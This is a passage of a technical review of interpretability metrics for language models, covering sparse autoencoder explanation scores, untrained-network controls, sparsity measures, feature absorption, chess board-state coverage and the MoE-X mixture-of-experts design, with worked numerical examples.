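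Weak activations particularly affect neurons' scores. When Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token, neurons scored higher without any change to the network, though still much lower than SAE features. An architecture that keeps few neurons active gets this benefit automatically, so it would be informative to also score the dense baseline with its weak activations removed.

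Scores also vary with how often a feature fires. In Naihin and Stambler's ordinary SAE, 22.3% of rarely active features passed the describe-then-predict test, compared with 14.8% of frequently active ones. In their separate set of smaller training runs, the pass rate was 53% when an SAE could use 10 features per token and 18% when it could use 160. A comparison that gives one architecture a sparser SAE than the other would mostly measure the difference in sparsity.

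Explanation scores, like human ratings, usually leave out dead features, and which features count as dead depends partly on the text. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never activated in 10 million tokens of web text cut into short passages. The figure was 5% with longer passages, and 1% with short passages from a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

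The number of dead features left out of the percentage can also differ greatly between designs. Naihin and Stambler trained two SAE designs without the usual extra loss term that revives dead features. A judge gave at least 4 out of 5 to 82.1% of the live features in the ordinary design and 80.1% in the new one. But the ordinary design had only 3,529 live features and the new one had 16,332, so the estimated totals of interpretable features were about 2,900 and 13,100. A results table should include the number of live features beside the percentage.

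### Scores from untrained networks

If a high explanation score were evidence of something a network had learned, an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this. (An earlier version had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

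- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and was also the judge in the fuzzing test. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

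For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively poorly. Bricken and colleagues had also found that explanation scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

With 100 features per SAE, overlapping scores rule out only large differences. The middle half of Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores lay between 0.67 and 0.86, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.14. If Heap and colleagues' scores varied as much, the standard error of a difference at one layer would be 0.02, and a true gap of 0.04 could easily be missed. Even so, a gap of 0.04 would be small for a comparison between a trained network and an untrained one.

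The likely reason is that random layers preserve much of the structure of their input. A random network still turns the word "papers" into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". Such features are easy to explain and predict, but they only identify the current word in the input.

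Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature depends on single tokens by the entropy of its activations:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t of the vocabulary. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise with depth. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. But some features in the trained model had both high entropy and high explanation scores, whereas in random models the scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

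Heap and colleagues claim that an average explanation score is poor evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more. Their result concerns SAE features. Individual neurons in a random network might well be harder to explain, so a study that scores neurons needs its own untrained control.

Other researchers have used a trained language model but randomised the SAE or the explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near its random starting values. They scored 200 live features of each SAE on a balanced yes-or-no test.

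| Random part | Score | Ordinary score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 0.51 | 0.76 | Paulo and colleagues, median, fuzzing |
| The whole SAE | 0.55 | 0.76 | Paulo and colleagues, median, fuzzing |
| Dictionary directions, kept near random ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | Korznikov and colleagues, mean accuracy |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For explanation scores, the evidence in the last row is weaker than it looks, because "near" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, and training can still move a direction substantially within that limit. For example, if r is the random starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, both of length one, then 0.8r + 0.6f meets the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f.

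More importantly, the explanation score depends on when a feature activates. The SAE's encoder, which computes the coefficients, determines this, and in that experiment the encoder could learn freely. With the encoder's weights fixed at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The test therefore did detect randomness in the encoder, which is the kind that most affects the score.

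For a comparison of architectures, the untrained network is the more important control, because a design can affect explanation scores before any training. Suppose architecture A scores 0.78 before training and 0.80 after, while architecture B scores 0.62 and 0.77. A has the higher final score, but training raised it by only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for B. A design that carries each token's identity unchanged into later layers could produce A's pattern. Reporting both scores, along with the entropy of the features, is better than reporting only the difference, because a score already near its maximum has little room to rise.

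### An effect that vanished with more features

Naihin and Stambler's main subject is a change to the SAE. An ordinary encoder scores feature i by an inner product, which grows with the length of the activation vector x as well as its alignment with the feature's direction $w_i$. Their cosine-scored SAE learns how much the length should count. Apart from a scale factor, its score is

$$s_i = \lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

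With a = 1 this is the ordinary inner product, and with a = 0 it depends only on the angle. One version learns a single value of a for all features, and another learns a separate value for each.

A pilot study with 200 features suggested that more of the rarely active features were interpretable in the version with separate values than in the ordinary SAE. Naihin and Stambler then scored 1,000 features from each of the three designs. The pattern disappeared, and they attribute the pilot result to noise. Among rarely active features, 22.3% passed for the ordinary SAE, 24.3% for the version with a single a, and 23.5% for the version with separate values. Over all features, the rates were 20.1%, 21.3% and 19.2%.

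With 200 features per design and a pass rate of about 20%, the difference between two designs' pass rates has a standard error of 4 points. If a third of those features fire rarely, the standard error for that group is about 7 points, so even a 13-point gap could be chance. Comparing several groups makes a false finding more likely. Someone who compares two new designs with the old one in three frequency bands makes six comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would pass a 5% significance test by chance 26% of the time.

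With 1,000 features per design, the standard error over all features falls to 1.8 points, which is small enough to rule out a large difference but not one of 3 points. A tie also does not mean that the dictionaries contain the same features, since the cosine-scored SAEs did much better on a test with labelled concepts. Naihin and Stambler would have needed at least 3,200 features per design to detect a true difference of 2 points in the pass rate. By Paulo and colleagues' estimates, fuzzing 6,400 features with Llama 70B as the judge would cost about $43.

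## Sparsity of coefficients, activations and weights

Explanation scores depend on which language model judges the explanations, whereas a program can compute sparsity from the numbers inside a network. But researchers use "sparsity" for three different quantities, and none of them measures interpretability directly.

### Three different counts

L0 is the number of nonzero entries in a list, so its meaning depends on the list:

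| Quantity | What it counts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient L0 | dictionary features with a nonzero coefficient, per token | the language model and the SAE |
| Neuron L0 | neurons with a nonzero activation, per token | the language model |
| Weight L0 | nonzero weights in the whole network | the language model |

A low value for one does not imply a low value for the others. In the earlier example of three features stored as arrows in a plane of two neurons, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87) when only feature B is active. Both neurons in the layer are active, so neuron L0 is 2, but an ideal dictionary needs only one coefficient. Similarly, a layer with a single nonzero weight per neuron has very few connections, yet all its neurons could be active on every token.

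Neuron L0, the number of neurons with nonzero activations, is useless for many activation functions. ReLU outputs exact zeros, but GeLU and SoLU output zero only when the input is exactly zero, so neuron L0 in a GeLU layer normally equals the layer's width, even if most of the activations are tiny. Counting only activations above a threshold avoids this, but the count depends on the threshold and on the scale of the activations.

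### Five formulas on the same vectors

Other measures take the sizes of the entries into account. For a vector c with N entries, using magnitudes throughout:

$$L_0 = \#\{j : c_j \neq 0\}, \qquad L_1 = \sum_j |c_j|, \qquad \text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{|c|_{(k)}}{L_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}, \qquad \kappa_4 = \sum_j \left(\frac{|c_j|}{L_2}\right)^4$$

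$L_2$ is the ordinary length of the vector, $|c|_{(k)}$ is its k-th smallest entry, and $\kappa_4$ is a form of kurtosis. Sparser vectors have lower L0 and L1 but higher values of the other three.

| Measure | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| L1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Hoyer measure is 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0), where $L_1 = L_2 = 4$ gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 1), and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1), where $L_1 = 4$ and $L_2 = 2$ give (2 − 2)/(2 − 1).

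The first two vectors have the same L1 norm, although one is as concentrated as possible and the other is perfectly even. Dividing the even vector, (1, 1, 1, 1), by four makes it the sparsest of the three by L1. SoLU makes this same change, so someone who measured L1 before the LayerNorm would record a large gain in sparsity for a vector whose entries were still equal.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from the study of unequal wealth, which explains some of the names:

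| Criterion | L0 | L1 | Kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving value from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling: multiplying every entry by a constant changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: adding a constant to every entry lowers sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning: joining the vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | no | no | no | no | yes |
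| Bill Gates: making one dominant entry even larger raises sparsity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies: adding zeros raises sparsity | yes, if L0 counts zeros | no | no | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria, but that doesn't make it the best choice for every purpose. If an architecture had two copies of every neuron, a reader would have twice as many active neurons to examine on each token, which would double L0 but leave the Gini index unchanged. Hurley and Rickard admit that cloning is an arguable criterion. The highest possible Gini index for N values is 1 − 1/N, which is why the table shows 0.75. L0 suits SAE coefficients, most of which are exactly zero, while Gini or Hoyer suits the neurons of a GeLU layer.

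Kurtosis needs extra care because the textbook definition usually subtracts the mean first, and the formula above does not. Researchers also compute it either across all the neurons on one token or across many tokens for one neuron, and the results can be quite different.

### L0 and the quality of the reconstruction

A coefficient L0 means little without the reconstruction error and the dictionary size, because a dictionary can have a very low L0 without being useful. If all its coefficients were always zero, its L0 would be 0, but the coefficients would carry no information about the activations. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but it would need as many entries as there are vectors in the data.

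Suppose an activation vector is the sum of four directions of length one, all at right angles, with coefficients 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Its squared length is 14.25. Dropping the smallest coefficients gives:

| Coefficient L0 | Squared error | Share of squared length reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 91% |
| 1 | 5.25 | 63% |

L0 falls from 4 to 1 even though the model and the dictionary stay the same. The only change is that more of the vector goes undescribed. Over many tokens, researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained:

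$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

A small reconstruction error can still matter if it removes information that later layers use. To check, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure the loss. When Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so their features describe a much worse model than the original. The loss increased by 0.47 nats, about 47 times the 0.01-nat gap between most SoLU models and their baselines.

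Some studies convert this loss into a fraction recovered:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. A high $L_{\text{zero}}$ can make a poor reconstruction look good. If the loss is 12 nats with zeroed activations, 3.3 with reconstructed activations and 3 with the original ones, R is 0.967 even though reconstruction has raised perplexity by 35%. Publishing the loss itself is better.

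Even a good loss after substitution doesn't show that an SAE has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues matched the loss of fully trained SAEs using SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. Naihin and Stambler compared an ordinary SAE with cosine-scored SAEs that had the same L0 (80), the same dictionary size (65,536) and almost the same fraction of variance explained (0.77). When a classifier could use only the single feature that best predicted a labelled concept, its accuracy was 0.667 with the ordinary SAE and 0.813 with one of the cosine-scored SAEs.

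### Why sparsity stands in for interpretability

The main argument for sparsity is that it picks out particular directions, though it also leaves fewer active features to interpret per token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without sparsity, many sets of directions reconstruct the same activations equally well. Suppose every token contains exactly one of two features, so the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs one coefficient per token. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees reconstructs the same vectors but needs two coefficients per token, 0.71 and ±0.71, which raises L1 from 1 to 1.41. Minimising either L0 or L1 recovers the original directions.

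The argument depends on features occurring separately. If every token contained both features, the activations would all be (1, 1). The rotated dictionary would then need only one coefficient and the correct one would need two, so choosing the sparser dictionary would give the wrong directions.

Evidence that sparser features are easier to understand is mixed. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), two common kinds of SAE tended to have lower detection scores with 128 active features per token than with 32. But a third kind, trained on all budgets up to 128 at once, scored almost the same at both settings. The link therefore depends at least partly on how the SAE was trained. Cunningham and colleagues correlated the kurtosis of each feature's activations across inputs with the feature's explanation score, and they report a correlation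 of 0.24 in their text but 0.15 in a table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

Sparsity alone does not determine how well features work. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one of the same width, adjusted to activate about as many features per token (a mean of 122.6, against 127.8 for the trained encoder). The random features could not reproduce the trained SAE's results in matching symbols. The distributions also differed despite the similar means. The random encoder's median was only 50 features, so a median or histogram is worth reporting beside the mean.

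The link is weaker still for neurons. Bricken and colleagues' models typically had only one active neuron at a time, but their neurons were still polysemantic. This can happen because 512 neurons, with exactly one active on each token, can distinguish at most 512 kinds of token. Text contains far more kinds than that, so some neurons must respond to several.

Researchers train weight-sparse transformers in search of small circuits because sparse weights leave fewer connections to trace. The percentage of zeros can be misleading, since a model with 1.2 billion weights, 99% of them zero, still has 12 million connections.

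### Features that absorb other features

A dictionary can become sparser without losing reconstruction quality if its features become less reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Let S be the direction for "starts with S" and H the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. On the token "short", the activation is S + H. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly:

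| Dictionary | Active on "short" | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and H | both features | 2 | 2 |
| S and (S + H)/√2 | only the combined feature | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser by both measures, and the two dictionaries behave identically on other words beginning with S. But the second dictionary's "starts with S" feature now has an exception that readers would not guess from its examples.

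Chanin and colleagues produced this in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged them as in the table. Given the feature rates in that experiment, the correct dictionary would average 0.40 active features per input and the absorbed one 0.35, so absorption lowered L0 by an eighth without worsening reconstruction.

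The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it failed to activate on "short". Another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating it had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but no significant effect once the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction.

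To measure how common this is, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the activations. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

A token counts as a case of absorption if the main features for its letter are all inactive and ablation shows that one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, carries the information. The absorption rate was higher for sparser SAEs and for wider dictionaries, and absorption occurred in every SAE tested. The measure is conservative because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has moved the letter information to another position. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes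 a version of this measure that uses projections onto the probe's direction.

Absorption is hard to detect with most of the measures in earlier sections. A rater looking at the strongest activations of the "starts with S" feature would see only words starting with S and would call it coherent. An intruder test would miss absorption for the same reason. A detection test could reveal it, but only if the test's inactive passages happened to include "short".

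### Dictionaries forced to the wrong L0

Absorption can occur even when an SAE has as many coefficients as it needs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied what happens when it has too few. Suppose half of all tokens contain two features, A and B, a quarter contain only A and a quarter only B. The directions have length one and are at right angles, and the SAE may use only one coefficient per token, although the average token contains 1.5 features. The squared errors are then:

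| Dictionary | A and B together | A alone | B alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and (A + B)/√2 (mixed) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The mixed dictionary has a quarter of the error but no separate feature for B. Training to minimise the error would therefore move an SAE away from the correct answer.

In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, the average input contained 11 of 50 features. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the true features. At an L0 of 5, every SAE feature mixed several true ones, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the true features held to the same L0. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many of the features were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a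 smaller toy model, they started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution.

The mixing also affects features that rarely occur together. Each dictionary feature acquires a negative component of the features that tend to be absent when it is present. Their example is a feature for French poetry that contains a small negative Harry Potter component.

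This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. In the toy model, a researcher using this method would reject the correct dictionary whenever L0 was below 11. Reporting reconstruction error beside L0 is still necessary because it shows when a dictionary describes very little, but it cannot identify which dictionary has the right features.

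A real language model has no known true L0. As a proxy, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average overlap between dictionary directions, where h is the number of features:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Mixed features share components, so their directions overlap more. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks peaked near the same point. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. (Extreme sparsity did not give the best scores in tests on chess either.)

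They say the proxy is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, because some of the curves have a long, flat bottom. In the absorption study, also on Gemma 2 2B, the cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 100, so the figure of 200 is not a general rule. The best value may depend on the concept, the layer and the dictionary.

Using the same L0 for both models may therefore make an architecture comparison unfair. If one architecture represents 100 features on a typical token and the other represents 200, SAEs with an L0 of 100 could capture the first model's features accurately but badly mix the second's. Training SAEs at several values of L0 for each architecture would show whether a difference between them depends on the choice of L0.

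### Whether activations are sparse sums at all

All of this assumes that activations really are sums of a few feature directions. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, were among the first to test the assumption with numbers. They fitted dictionaries to activations and looked for a measure that would recover the true number of active features in synthetic data. The plain count of nonzero coefficients was too high. Two alternatives worked better, the simpler of which divides L1 by the largest coefficient:

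$$S_1 = \frac{\lVert\alpha\rVert_1}{\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty}$$

Dividing the sum of the absolute coefficients by the largest absolute coefficient gives 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1) at any scale. For (4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it gives 1.08, whereas L0 is 4. The other alternative, the normalised loss, adds a penalty for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Both measures were close to the true number of active features up to about 20, then levelled off.

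Deng and colleagues applied the normalised loss to the token embeddings of small BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. The embeddings all had much lower values than random vectors from a Gaussian distribution, as one would expect of sparse sums. They examined every layer of four BERT models and found that the first and last layers were the sparsest. BERT embeddings were slightly sparser than TinyStories embeddings, but the two families differ in training text as well as architecture.

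These results show only that the activations have structure that Gaussian noise lacks. Other kinds of structure, such as clusters, could also produce a lower value than noise. Heap and colleagues found that the SAE features of random transformers were often easy to explain, which suggests that some of the structure comes from the text itself. The method also could not have measured an L0 near 200.

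Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with no bend in the curve to indicate a natural number of features. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. The toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* weaken that inference, because they show that a correct decomposition can exist without producing a visible bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite work that found some concepts arranged in circles, which single directions cannot capture.

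*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the assumption stricter by requiring every activation to be a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary, with no negative coefficients. Its main theorem is that if such a system exists and the inputs are varied enough, the system is "rigid", which would leave researchers little freedom to choose different features. The theorem does not establish that language models have such a system, and an early SAE left out enough to raise perplexity from 25 to 40.

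## Known labels and circuit size as tests of interpretability

A sparse description can still have the wrong features, so some researchers check features against known facts about the input, such as where the pieces stand in a chess game. Others count how many connections a model needs to perform a task. Neither method requires a judge to decide whether a feature looks meaningful.

### Board-state coverage

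Chess is convenient for this purpose because anyone can replay the written moves of a game to find out what stood on each square. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and never saw a board. The 12 kinds of piece (six in each colour) and 64 squares give 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "a white knight is on f3".

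Their main measure, board-state coverage, comes from earlier work by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) on SAEs. It treats a feature as a detector that answers yes whenever its activation exceeds some fraction t of its maximum. For each property, a program tries every feature and a range of thresholds, keeps the best F1 score, and then averages over all the properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{i,\,t}\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

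G is the set of properties and $\phi_{i,t}$ is the detector made from feature i with threshold t. Precision, P, is the share of its yes answers that are right. Recall, R, is the share of true cases it finds. Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 300 of 1,000 positions, and one neuron gives these (invented) results:

| Threshold | Yes answers | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
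| 50% of maximum | 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 30% of maximum | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The neuron's score for this property is 0.74, and if no other neuron does better, that number goes into the average.

A detector that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46 here, so a score for one common property means little. The average over all 768 properties is harder to inflate this way. At most 32 of them are true at once, because a board holds at most 32 pieces, so always answering yes would average at most 0.08. A neuron that responded only to the first few moves of a game would score higher, because most pieces are still on their starting squares then. Scoring an untrained network would show how much of a coverage score comes from cues like this.

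Yang and colleagues also report a stricter measure, board reconstruction. They take only the detectors with a precision of at least 0.95 on training games, use them to predict the whole board in test games, and compute the F1 score of that prediction. The neuron in the table would contribute nothing at either threshold.

Both measures count only properties on the list. A neuron that responded to any rook on an open file would make sense to a chess player, but it would be a poor detector of a rook on any particular square. Coverage also takes the maximum over all features, so adding neurons to a layer can raise the score but never lower it.

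### Width and sparsity in chess models

That last property matters for Yang and colleagues' first experiment, which varied the width of the feedforward layers. Wider layers had higher coverage, and widening only the hidden layer was more efficient than also widening the residual stream. A model with a residual stream of 512 numbers and 8,192 hidden neurons had a coverage of 0.53. A model with 2,048 hidden neurons, plus an SAE with 4,096 features, reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters.

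The wide model had twice as many candidates for each property as the SAE. The SAE also described the residual stream rather than the hidden layer. Scoring random subsets of 4,096 neurons from the wide model would show how much of the gap remains when both have the same number of candidates.

In their second experiment, Yang and colleagues made the activations sparser, either by replacing GeLU with ReLU or by keeping only the k largest activations. Sparser activations usually raised coverage, especially in larger models, but the sparsest models did not always score best, and they found the best level of sparsity hard to identify. In one of their later results, however, a dense model with 4,096 hidden neurons had lower coverage with ReLU (0.312) than with GeLU (0.356).

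Coverage kept rising after the validation loss had levelled off, much as the number of monosemantic neurons did in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, so two architectures with the same loss could differ in coverage because one had trained for longer.

### Routing tokens to the sparsest experts

Very wide layers are expensive, so Yang and colleagues turned to mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few groups of neurons (experts) on each token. A router gives each expert a weight $\omega_j$, which is zero for all but a few. If expert j has hidden activations $z^{(j)}$ and output matrix $W^{(j)}$, the layer computes

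$$\hat y = \sum_j \omega_j W^{(j)} z^{(j)} = \left[W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(M)}\right]\left[\omega_1 z^{(1)}; \dots; \omega_M z^{(M)}\right]$$

The right-hand side is one wide feedforward layer in which most activations are zero. In the chess models, eight experts of 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons, of which 4,096 belong to the two chosen experts.

MoE-X, their design, changes two things. The experts use ReLU, so many neurons within a chosen expert are also inactive. The router then picks the experts it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would waste the computation that routing is meant to save, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's input weights as draws from normal distributions, which makes the input to each neuron normal as well, with a mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ that depend on the token. ReLU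 leaves a neuron active when its input is positive, so for an expert with D neurons

$$\lVert z^{(j)}\rVert_0 \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 2,048, a ratio of 0 predicts 1,024 active neurons and a ratio of −1 predicts 325. The router would prefer the second expert. Its scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the experts' actual numbers of active neurons, and it reduced neuron L0 from about 313 to 166.

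Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with other designs that use the same number of parameters per token. The "Switch" rows here and below refer to a standard mixture-of-experts transformer, and GEGLU is an activation function that multiplies two projections of the input together:

| Chess model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
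| Dense, GEGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The GEGLU model had the lowest loss and the lowest coverage, so someone choosing by perplexity would have picked the design whose neurons matched the board least well. However, the five models' losses differed by at most 0.007. SoLU scored below GeLU on both chess measures, even though human raters had found more readable neurons in SoLU language models. These results don't strictly conflict, because a neuron can respond to a clear theme other than a piece on a square.

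MoE-X and Switch differ by only 0.004 on coverage, which is no evidence of a real difference without error bars. The gain in reconstruction is larger, and nearly all of it comes from ReLU. Changing the experts' activation from GeLU to ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new router added only 0.011.

The comparison with the dense model favors MoE-X, which started from the weights of a trained dense model. Yang and colleagues chose this starting point because each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens and would otherwise get too little training. Continuing to train the dense model raised its coverage to 0.377 and its reconstruction to 0.674. MoE-X trained from scratch had slightly better coverage, at 0.398, but slightly worse reconstruction, at 0.657. MoE-X's score of 0.840 therefore depends on the pretrained weights as well as the architecture.

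### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text, along with GPT-2 and Switch models, and measured perplexity on four test sets:

| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 | 44.36 |
| GPT-2 Small with SAE | 124M plus SAE | 31.60 | 38.21 | 55.33 | 49.16 |
| Switch Small | 180M | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 | 38.90 |
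| MoE-X Small | 180M | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 | 35.70 |
| Switch Medium | 555M | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X Medium | 555M | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 | 35.16 |

MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on every test, but it used about 50% more parameters per token and stored many more in total. Unlike the chess experiments, this comparison did not match active parameters. Switch is the better baseline because it is the same size as MoE-X. On OpenWebText, the perplexity of MoE-X was 5.8% higher than Switch's at the small size and 4.2% lower at the medium size. Across the eight comparisons with Switch, MoE-X did better in three and worse in five.

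The MoE-X paper measures interpretability with the detection test of Paulo and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the explanations. It scores 1,000 random features per model, each on 100 activating passages spread evenly over the range of activations and 100 other passages. MoE-X Small did about as well as an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X Medium did better. The results appear only in a chart with 95% intervals. MoE-X Medium's advantage over the SAE could come from its size, since the SAE was applied to a small model.

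The features listed for MoE-X include colons in timestamps, currency symbols before numbers, and ellipses. Heap and colleagues found such token-level features easy to explain even in untrained networks, so the detection scores need an untrained MoE-X as a control.

### Counting the connections a task needs

Labels describe single features but not how they combine to produce an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured this by the size of the circuit a model uses for a task. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after every training step. They gradually reduced the number they kept, and in their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations, but only to 1 in 4.

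They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it chooses a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads one number from the residual stream or writes one to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel of the stream and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

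To find a small circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every node a switch that, when off, fixes the node at its mean activation over the training data (mean ablation). An optimizer adjusted the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on, and a final search kept just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15. A loss of 0.15 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of $e^{-0.15}$, or about 0.86, for the right answer.

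The reported size is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across all tasks, so halving a small circuit lowers it as much as halving a large one. For two tasks whose circuits have 20 and 2,000 edges, the reported size is 200, while the ordinary average is 1,010.

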